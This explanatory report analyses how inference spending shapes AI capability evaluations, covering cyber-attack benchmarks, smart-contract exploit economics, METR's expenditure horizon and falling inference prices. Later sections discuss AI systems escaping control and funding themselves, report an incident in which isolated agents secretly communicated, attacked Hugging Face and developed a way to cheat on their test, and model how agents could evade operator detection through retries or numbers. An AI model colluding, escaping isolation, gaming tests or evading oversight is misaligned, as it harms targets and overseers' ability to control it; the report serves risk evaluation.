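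AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, The Last Ones (the 32-step attack on a company network described earlier) and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At the average price per token in AISI's 50-million-token tests, a 100-million-token run would cost about $20.

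The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get the extra performance. Over this range, money can partly replace skill, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that only experts would get the higher scores.

Using a newer model helped much more than increasing the budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Even if Opus gained the full 59% from a tenfold budget, it would reach only about 15.6 steps. An attacker with access to the latest model may therefore do better than a richer attacker limited to older ones.

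Steps are also an imperfect measure of what an attacker gains. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the full attack. An attacker who needs the final step gets nothing from the first 22, except perhaps a better starting point for another attempt. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. Models have improved quickly since then, and McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

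More expensive models aren't always better. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests agents on real vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In its exploitation tasks, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at $0.37 a case, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. An attacker who could afford only the cheapest of the three would have a model that scored 5.7 percentage points below the best.

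### Break-even points for smart-contract exploits

Smart contracts are useful for studying the attacker's cost condition because V has a market price. Researchers can copy the state of a blockchain, run an exploit on the copy, and count the money it would have stolen. This test also shows whether the exploit works, at almost no cost, so t is close to zero.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent called A1 and tested it with six models on 36 past incidents. They ran each model twice on each incident, and the agent could try out up to five exploits per run. They then modelled a race between an attacker and a defender who both have this technology and are equally likely to win. If a fraction ρ of contracts is vulnerable, an exploit is worth V, and scanning a contract costs c, then

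attacker's expected profit per scan = ρV ÷ 2 − c

The attacker breaks even when V = 2c ÷ ρ. If c is $3 and one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable (ρ = 0.001), the break-even V is $6,000. The model's defender reports the flaw for a reward of 10% of V, so the defender breaks even only when V reaches $60,000.

The $6,000 break-even value is probably somewhat too low. Gervais and Zhou took the $3 from OpenAI's o3-pro, but they report elsewhere that its runs cost $3.59 on average. The formula also assumes that every scan of a vulnerable contract finds the flaw, but o3-pro succeeded in only 39 of 72 runs, or 54%. If both sides have that success rate and each wins half of the flaws that both find, the attacker gets about 40% of the flaws instead of 50%. Together, the two corrections raise the break-even value to about $9,000.

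The share of contracts that are vulnerable matters far more. If it falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the attacker's break-even value rises from $6,000 to $600,000. The attacker also needs enough money to keep scanning after bad luck. At one in 1,000, reaching a vulnerable contract takes 1,000 scans on average and costs $3,000, but an attacker with exactly $3,000 has a 37% chance of scanning no vulnerable contract.

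Gervais and Zhou conclude that the technology could favour attackers, because an exploit worth $100,000 pays for 33,000 more scans, while the 10% reward pays for only 3,300. This comparison applies to people who hunt for rewards. But a contract's owner could lose its full value and needs to scan only that contract, so a $3 scan is worth the money even if it is unlikely to find a flaw.

Small costs other than inference can change which model is cheapest to use. In a separate calculation, Gervais and Zhou added $3 to each scan for infrastructure. The table uses their success rates and average model costs to estimate the cost of one working exploit, assuming that one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable and nobody else is competing.

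| Model | Success rate on vulnerable contracts | Model cost per scan | Cost per exploit, model only | Cost per exploit with $3 overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 54% | $3.59 | $6,600 | $12,200 |
| o3 | 43% | $0.35 | $800 | $7,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | $0.56 | $2,200 | $14,200 |
| Qwen3 | 18% | $0.03 | $170 | $16,800 |

Qwen3 is by far the cheapest of the four models on token prices alone, but the most expensive once the overhead is included.

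Starting late also reduces the payoff. Gervais and Zhou estimated that o3-pro would have found an exploit before the real attack 46.5% of the time if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27.0% if it started a day later, and 21.0% if it started a week later. They also write that scanning with o3-pro stays profitable after a 30-day delay even if only 0.1% of contracts are vulnerable, but their other figures contradict this. They cap the revenue from an exploit at $20,000, so with 0.1% of contracts vulnerable, a scan after a week's delay would bring in at most $4.20 on average and cost at least $6. The caption to their profit chart gives the required share of vulnerable contracts as 0.6%, which fits the other figures better.

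Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025), in a project for the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, tested contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 that met conditions including public code and at least $1,000 available for trading. An agent using GPT-5 then scanned each contract once in simulation.

| Result | Amount |
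|---|---|
| Total inference cost | $3,476 |
| Cost per scan | $1.22 |
| Vulnerable contracts found | 2 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract | $1,738 |
| Revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Profit per exploit | $109 |

The total profit was $218, which would barely pay for a few hours of a programmer's time. Xiao and colleagues counted only the inference cost, not the labour of building the agent or the risk of being caught. However, they consider the cost per vulnerable contract a rough upper bound, because an attacker could filter out more of the contracts that aren't vulnerable before scanning.

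Two discoveries are also too few to estimate the cost per discovery precisely. Over many repeats of the experiment on similar contracts, it could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000. Timing also affected the payoff, since the larger exploit was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it but would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak a few months earlier.

The experiment gives some support to Gervais and Zhou's assumptions. The agent found vulnerabilities in two of 2,849 contracts, or 0.07%, close to the 0.1% in their main example. But if a competitor had beaten the agent to the money half the time, as in their model, total expected revenue would have been $1,847 and the scan would have lost about $1,600. Competition did appear in practice. An anonymous rescuer recovered the money at risk in one contract and returned it to its owners. A real attacker used the flaw in the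 other contract to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

Most of the money in both studies came from a few large exploits. One incident accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million A1 took in simulation. Xiao and colleagues also tested models on contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, and two of the 19 contracts the models exploited accounted for 92% of the value. An attacker with a small budget will usually find only small exploits or none, while one with more money can keep searching until they find a large one.

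But the supply of targets is limited. For $3,476, the agent scanned every contract that passed the filters. To spend $1 million, someone would have to relax the filters, wait for new contracts, or search the same ones more thoroughly. The relevant measure for an opportunistic thief is therefore the success rate at a few dollars per target, across many targets. For a state trying to break into one particular system, it is the success rate on that system after spending perhaps millions of dollars.

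Attacks that count equally as successes can also differ greatly in payoff. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated money and Opus took $3.5 million. A benchmark that records only success or failure would give them the same score.

### When testing an answer is expensive

In biology, testing an answer often requires an experiment, which takes time, materials and skilled work. Inference may then be a very small part of the total cost, and a high pass@k may help little in practice.

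Suppose a model suggests a laboratory procedure for $10, and each suggestion has a 10% chance of being right. Testing each one costs $5,000 and takes two weeks. Finding a procedure that works takes ten tests on average, for a total of $50,000 and 20 weeks. The ten suggestions cost only $100, so making the model free would hardly change the total cost.

The model's pass@10 is 65%, but someone who can run only one experiment still has a 10% chance of success unless they can tell which suggestion is best. Similarly, repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam helped much less when the models got no feedback.

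Inference spending still matters when experiments are costly, but buying one good answer becomes more useful relative to buying many cheap ones. If spending $1,000 on each answer raised the chance of success from 10% to 20%, the expected number of experiments would fall from ten to five. The total cost would fall from about $50,000 to $30,000, even though each answer would cost 100 times as much.

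Practical skill is a further limit. If a beginner succeeds only half the time even with a correct procedure, the chance that an experiment works falls from 10% to 5%, and the expected cost doubles. A failed experiment also doesn't show whether the instructions or the execution was at fault. For biology, an evaluator should therefore focus mainly on the quality of a single answer at several budgets, and on how well people of the relevant skill level can act on it.

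Another reason the cyber results may not carry over to biology is that AISI's evidence for gains at large budgets comes only from cyber tasks. AISI cautions that it remains to be seen whether other fields behave the same way.

### Should a safety threshold name a budget?

AI developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Brown proposes that these frameworks account for use at high compute. A developer could do this by stating the budget at which each threshold applies.

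The main reason to name a budget is that a threshold can be ambiguous without one. If a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, two evaluators could disagree about whether it "can" perform the task. Naming a budget would also require the developer to say which actors it is worried about. For safety and policy decisions, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing successive models at the same budgets, over a wide range of budgets.

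However, a fixed budget goes out of date as prices fall, and a model could be below the threshold at that budget while its score is still rising steeply with spending. AISI says policymakers and developers need accurate estimates of the ceiling on a model's capability, not scores at fixed budgets.

But scores may not reach a ceiling within the range that anyone can test. In AISI's simulated network attacks, scores did not plateau up to 100 million tokens, so each result held only for the budget tested. In such cases, the closest substitute for a ceiling is the score at the largest budget that a plausible attacker would pay for, and someone still has to choose that budget.

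Measuring that score directly would often be impractical. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at $10 million an attempt, would cost $3.55 billion. Large budgets can also take a long time to spend, and Brown points out that the only sure way to know what a system will do after a month is to run it for a month. He proposes projecting results from smaller budgets, but the software and network-attack results showed that such projections can be badly wrong in either direction.

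A threshold that specifies an actor and a sum of money would avoid some of these problems. It might refer to "a person without specialist training who has $10,000", and the evaluator would then convert the sum into tokens at current prices. The sum should cover all the terms in the cost condition, since in biology most of the money would be spent on laboratory work. Evaluators could test this directly in cybersecurity, where even ten attempts at the full $10,000 would cost $100,000. For states, they would have to rely on projections and leave a wide margin for error.

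GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that training-compute thresholds may become less useful as triggers for scrutiny and safeguards when performance depends more on inference. A model below the threshold could still become dangerous if someone spends enough on running it. A company that hosts a model can limit or monitor what each customer spends, although an attacker may split the work among several accounts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no such control, and the only limit is the computing power the user can obtain.

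## Which cost levels matter for autonomous AI?

An AI system can also contribute to harm that no one intended. The relevant budget then depends on who pays for the computation, and an evaluator needs to consider at least three situations.

| Situation | Source of the money | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research inside a developer | The developer's research budget | Whether the next dollar buys more progress from AI or from people |
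| An AI system keeps itself running outside anyone's control | What the system can earn or steal | Income compared with running cost |
| An agent does something harmful while working for its operator | The operator's budget for other work | What the agent can do before someone stops it |

### When AI is a better buy than researchers

Faster AI research isn't harmful in itself, but it could produce dangerous capabilities before developers and governments are ready for them. How much AI speeds up research depends partly on whether it gives better value than the researchers a developer could pay instead. METR (2026) proposed a measure of this, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on a problem:

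expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) is the human's. The definition assumes that agents progress quickly at first and then slow down, which is what METR saw in earlier benchmarks. If agents did better than humans at every budget, the horizon would have no finite value.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

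METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records to estimate what people spend on such improvements. The six took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six known cases. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500.

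The true cost could be much higher. One contributor estimated that he had spent another 500 hours during the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over his 18 records, that time adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records in the interviews took.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including model calls and the use of 32 chips for experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

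The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these checks, so each had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table shows how the two best results depend on the assumed cost of human work.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 for each 1% | $120 | $160 |
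| Horizon if people need $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR writes that the models rank roughly the same under all three assumptions, but GPT-5.5 is ahead under the lowest. The $14,400 figure is an extrapolation because it is more than METR let any agent spend.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but would have rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. Opus's usable speedup was therefore about 0.9%, worth $2,250 of human work at METR's main estimate. Contributors had done about $250,000 worth of work since the contest began. METR concluded that agents working alone had made little difference to progress on NanoGPT.

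### What an enhancement would have to change

Suppose an agent finds a 1.3% speedup for $2,000 and then finds nothing more. People would have to spend $3,250 to get the same speedup, so the expenditure horizon is $3,250. If a better scaffold halves the agent's costs, the horizon stays at $3,250, because the agent still stops at 1.3%. If another scaffold lets the agent reach 2.6% for $4,000, the horizon doubles to $6,500.

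Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs with METR's own scaffold. METR thinks a more economical scaffold could have avoided many of these experiments, but it doesn't expect the savings to change the horizon much. Cheaper tokens would help even less, because if experiments make up 80% of the cost, free inference would save only 20%.

An agent's costs matter more when human work is cheap. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1% of speedup, a 1.3% speedup would be worth $1,300, and an agent that cost $2,000 to produce it would be too expensive. Halving the agent's costs to $1,000 would raise the horizon to $1,300. This threshold probably explains why the real horizons fell sharply, to $120 and $160, under the lowest estimate of human costs.

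METR also describes a second measure, the cost saving, which is the largest difference between what an improvement would have cost with human work and what the agent spent on it. If human work costs $2,500 for each 1%, the agent in the example saves $1,250, and the cheaper scaffold raises the saving to $2,250. This measure is a better guide to how to spend the next dollar. The agent finds no further improvements after the first $2,000, so the developer should switch to paying people then instead of waiting until spending reaches $3,250.

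Running the agent again wouldn't double the gain. According to METR, the agent can find only some kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds those that the first already found. To raise the horizon substantially, an enhancement has to help the agent find kinds of improvement that it currently misses. In METR's runs, the agents mostly adjusted numerical settings, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. The maintainer's favourite change was a faster way of loading the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each training step took.

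NanoGPT is only one problem, and several of its features affect the result. Some of the records before number 78 already included AI-generated improvements, so the easiest gains for an agent may have been taken. Progress on NanoGPT has also been unusually steady, and the method works less well on problems where large breakthroughs are separated by long periods without progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test several newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

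The method also needs a goal that someone can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a later test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

### People and AI working together

The expenditure horizon treats AI and people as alternatives, but researchers usually work with AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This measures the newer model's advantage in human hours. A comparison in dollars would also have to include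 what each model cost to run.

AI developers already spend far more on agents than most evaluations allow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000. A researcher on METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour would earn $1,200 in an eight-hour day. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its models, but a test with a budget of a few dollars per task is still probably a poor measure of what AI can do inside an AI developer.

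OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its members. These answers concern the value of having agents at all, so they don't show whether the last $100 of the daily $2,400 achieved more than $100 of a colleague's time would have.

thezvi's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. If that is right, AI can speed up research considerably even when agents working alone have expenditure horizons of only a few thousand dollars.

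### An AI system that pays its own way

An AI system that escaped its operator's control would need computing power to keep running, and nobody would be paying for it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for such a system to support itself:

expected income ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + the cost of failures

MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run, and one agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. A week at $1 an hour costs $168, so an agent with both that cost and that income would have about $32 left.

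More capable agents can cost much more. A Russian news report on OpenAI's data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts average use at 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day. If that figure and the $2,400 both describe a typical researcher, an hour of agent work costs about $50 at list prices. A week of continuous work at that rate would cost $8,400.

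An enhancement that raises an agent's score can make it less able to support itself. Suppose an agent does freelance jobs, and customers pay only for acceptable work.

| | Cheap scaffold | Expensive scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 30% |
| Cost per job attempted | $1 | $40 |
| Average profit if the job pays $100 | $4 | −$10 |
| Average profit if the job pays $200 | $9 | $20 |

The agent breaks even when a job pays as much as the agent's cost per success, which is $20 with the cheap scaffold and about $133 with the expensive one. The expensive scaffold is the better choice only for jobs that pay more than $156. An evaluator who looked only at the highest score would overlook the agent with the cheap scaffold, which could cover its costs on low-paid work.

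The example leaves out the 19 out of 20 customers who would get unacceptable work from the cheap scaffold and might complain or stop hiring. Qu and colleagues cite a 2.5% success rate for a leading agent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. An agent that fails so often could lose access to customers long before it ran out of money.

One anecdote fits this pattern, though nobody seems to have verified it. The blog samiopenlife, which presents itself as the work of an AI agent, reports spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days. The spending came to only $30 a day, or $1.25 an hour. But platforms suspended or limited its accounts, one marketplace rejected all its bids, and another never sent it any work.

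Inference seems cheap for tasks that models can do. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates that current models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. Even if that figure covers only a single attempt and half of attempts fail, each success costs about 6% as much as human work. For an agent trying to support itself financially, finding and satisfying customers may be harder than paying for tokens.

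Theft is another possible source of income, but the agent in Xiao and colleagues' smart-contract simulation stole barely enough to cover its inference costs. A system that stole computing power instead of money would have no inference bill as long as the owner didn't notice.

Even a profitable agent would need savings to cover occasional expensive runs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) reports that the cost of running the same agent on the same task can vary by a factor of 30, and that agents can't predict their own token costs. An agent that averages $4 profit a job could lose the profit from several jobs on one unusually long run.

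To survive shutdowns, the system would also have to start new copies faster than others could remove them. Each copy would have to cover its own running cost, and copies offering the same service would compete for the same customers. Qu and colleagues consider self-supporting agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge little evidence of agents sustaining themselves for long in realistic conditions.

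### An agent spending its operator's budget

An agent that does something harmful during its ordinary work can use whatever computing power, tools and running time its operator has provided for other purposes, so it doesn't need an income.

An incident in July 2026 shows how large such a budget can be. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

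The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know. They describe the agents' transcripts as extremely long, but OpenAI redacted some of the figures, and the report doesn't give the attack's cost. At $50 an hour each, 700 agents would cost $35,000 an hour, or $840,000 a day. Few of the individual attackers or self-supporting agents discussed so far could pay that, but these agents didn't have to. Even the investigation used about $400,000 worth of model calls, mostly because there was too much material for people to read.

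An evaluator studying this kind of risk should therefore count the budget of the whole deployment. With a limit of $100 per agent, 10,000 agents can spend $1 million. The total matters most if agents can share what they learn. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

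Expensive enhancements can also matter here. If the operator has already given its agents an expensive scaffold, a misbehaving agent can use it without paying for it. The evaluator should test the model with the tools, memory and time limits it will have in actual use.

### When one failure gives the agent away

A model that fails a benchmark task can simply try again. An agent that fails at something its operator has forbidden may leave evidence, and the operator may shut it down. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the operator notices a failed attempt with probability d. If the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught, then

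chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table compares an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts with one that succeeds on 30%.

| Chance that the operator notices a failure | Agent with 5% per attempt | Agent with 30% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 46% |
| 100% | 5% | 30% |

When the operator almost never notices failures, retries make up for most of the difference between the two agents. When the operator notices every failure, each agent gets only one attempt, so pass@1 is the relevant score.

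The enhancements that matter most are then different from those that raise pass@k. For example, a high temperature can raise pass@k but make a single attempt less reliable. Extra reasoning before each action could help the agent more, because it lets the agent correct mistakes before they have any visible effect.

Small improvements in reliability also become more valuable. METR notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. Suppose an action has 20 steps, and a visible mistake at any of them would raise the alarm. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing all 20. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

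### Many agents at once

Low reliability offers less protection when many agents act at once. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The operator will almost certainly see failures, but by then a successful agent may already have done damage.

The outcome depends on how quickly the operator reacts. Suppose each attempt takes an hour, and the operator stops every agent three hours after the first failures. Each of the 1,000 agents can then make four attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to 98%. Now suppose an enhancement doubles the success rate to 0.2% but makes each attempt take four hours. Each agent then has time for only one attempt, and the chance of at least one success is 86%. The slower method is more reliable per attempt but less dangerous in this case. If the operator could stop the agents before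 they finished their first attempts, neither method would work.

Agents can make a lot of progress in a few hours. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, the agents in the July incident developed a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours. An operator whose staff check the logs only once a day could miss that until the next morning.

However, copies of one model are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because they have the same weaknesses and face the same safeguards. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a safeguard stops every copy, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that gives each copy a 1% chance of success. Each copy's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 copies succeeds falls from 63% to about 10%. Communication between copies can raise this chance, since one that finds the flaw can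 tell the rest.

Using many agents is also a disadvantage when they have to remain undetected for a long time. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1% chance of giving itself away, the chance that all of them stay undetected is about 0.004%. Many unreliable agents are therefore a greater threat when a single quick success does lasting damage than when the harm depends on long secrecy, which requires agents that very rarely make a visible mistake.

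## How long does a high price keep a capability out of reach?

Someone with $10 to spend on a task can buy more capability with it every year, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. If the cost falls by the same factor each year, then

years until affordable = ln(current cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly price-fall factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The expensive o3-preview run on ARC-AGI-1, for example, cost $4,560 a puzzle. To reach $10, that cost has to fall 456-fold, which takes 2.4 years at 13-fold a year and 3.8 years at fivefold a year. Because of the logarithms, a much higher starting price adds fairly little to the wait. At 13-fold a year, even $45,600 would fall to $10 in 3.3 years.

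The formula also works in reverse. To estimate what a person with $10 per task could do in t years, an evaluator can test today's systems with a larger budget:

test budget = affordable cost × (yearly price-fall factor)^t

For two years ahead, the test budget is $250 at fivefold a year and $1,690 at 13-fold.

### What the published rates measure

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It tracks the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, so it includes savings from both lower token prices and using fewer tokens.

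Prices for individual capabilities can fall much faster than this average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question in January 2025. GPT-5.6 Luna later reached about the same score for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that the price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, which is more than 80-fold a year. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the release date they give, 31 January 2025, is that of the smaller o3-mini.

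Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year. They also found that the price of running frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can be true because buyers who always want the best available score pay for larger models and longer reasoning, while those satisfied with last year's score can use a cheaper model.

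Better algorithms explain only part of the fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms cut the cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate uses open-weight models and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Multiplying the two effects implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 4.8 a year, close to the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range for the total fall.

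The remaining decline could come from changes in providers' pricing and from extra training. A developer can distil a large model into a smaller one, or train a small model on far more text than would be economical if training were the only cost. Both methods increase the one-time cost of training but reduce the cost of each task.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead measured the price per token of models with the same estimated capability. It combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and used a regression to separate changes in price from changes in capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the quality-adjusted decline came from developers releasing better models at prices close to those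 of the models they surpassed. From January to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price did not fall.

| What the measure holds constant | Yearly fall | Time from $4,560 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score, reached in the cheapest way | 13-fold | 2.4 years |
| A benchmark score, in Gundlach and colleagues' data | 5- to 10-fold | 2.7 to 3.8 years |
| A benchmark score and hardware prices | 3.2-fold | 5.2 years |
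| Estimated capability, priced per token | 1.7-fold | 12 years |

The first two rates suit the formula best, because an actor pays for a completed task and benefits from cheaper hardware. The 12-year figure would be right only if future models needed as many tokens for the task as today's.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. Two of his series rose and one fell, but none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. All three series covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data and relied on token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026, which he applied to every earlier month. The November 2026 version of his paper withdraws the first version's per-task result, so that result is not evidence that the cost of completed work has stopped falling.

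Even for the same benchmark, the method of averaging can enormously change the estimated rate at which costs fall. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated how fast the cost of reaching several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was falling. The median rate was 73-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the more precise estimates was 32,000-fold a year, mainly because one of the scores was at first extremely expensive to reach, using o1. Without that score, the weighted average was 27-fold.

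The rate may also change over time. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news article on Epoch AI's report, the fall in cost across the five benchmarks slowed from 66% a quarter at first to 32% after two years, or from about 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year. The cost would fall from $4,560 to $10 in 1.4 years at the first rate and in four years at the second. On some tasks, the cost stayed the same for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so the formula is better for estimating a rough range than a date.

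### The fall in the price of ARC-AGI-1 performance

For ARC-AGI-1, the formula would have overestimated the wait. The o3-preview run that cost $4,560 a puzzle scored 87.5% in December 2024. In 2026, according to thezvi, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle. The cost fell almost 8,800-fold in less than two years. At a rate of 13-fold a year, that drop would have taken 3.5 years.

One reason the price fell so fast is that o3-preview's last few points were extremely expensive. Its cheaper run cost about $26 a puzzle, and spending about $4,500 more per puzzle added 11.8 points. A new model that scores 12 points higher than the cheaper run with a few samples makes that extra spending unnecessary. Measured from the cheaper run, the cost fell only about 50-fold, which would take 1.5 years at a rate of 13-fold a year. A price from the flat part of a capability curve, where more spending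 adds little, can therefore fall much faster than an average rate suggests.

The size of the fall also depends on the price assumed for o3-preview's tokens. ARC Prize's three successive estimates of that price would make the fall about 6,600-fold, 66,000-fold or 8,800-fold.

Both o3-preview and the earlier Gemini 3 seem to have been trained on ARC data. This probably helped too, but nobody knows how much each model gained from it. If Gemini gained more, the fall in price would be smaller on unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty.

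Zhu was able to test nine of the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models on his capability scale. Six worked differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated distances between them. The estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 53% to 30% with one common correction for measurement error, and from 40% to 29% with the method Zhu had chosen in advance. The second difference could be due to chance.

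### Will inference costs remain a burden?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that relying on inference creates a lasting economic burden, because the cost recurs with every task. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, so users must buy more inference to get most of the benefit.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises Ord's evidence, which comes mostly from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second improvement is roughly half as large, Ord estimated that matching the first would take 10,000 (100²) times as much reinforcement learning.

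Epoch AI agrees that inference can be expensive when a capability first appears, but doubts that it stays expensive. Developers can reduce the cost by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips. In its example, if costs fell tenfold a year, a complex task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold estimate uncertain, because the chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axes, and because training methods have since improved.

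The evidence from FrontierMath is less dramatic. Reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. That is equivalent to roughly fivefold a year, at the bottom of the five- to tenfold range that Epoch AI gave before it published its 13-fold estimate.

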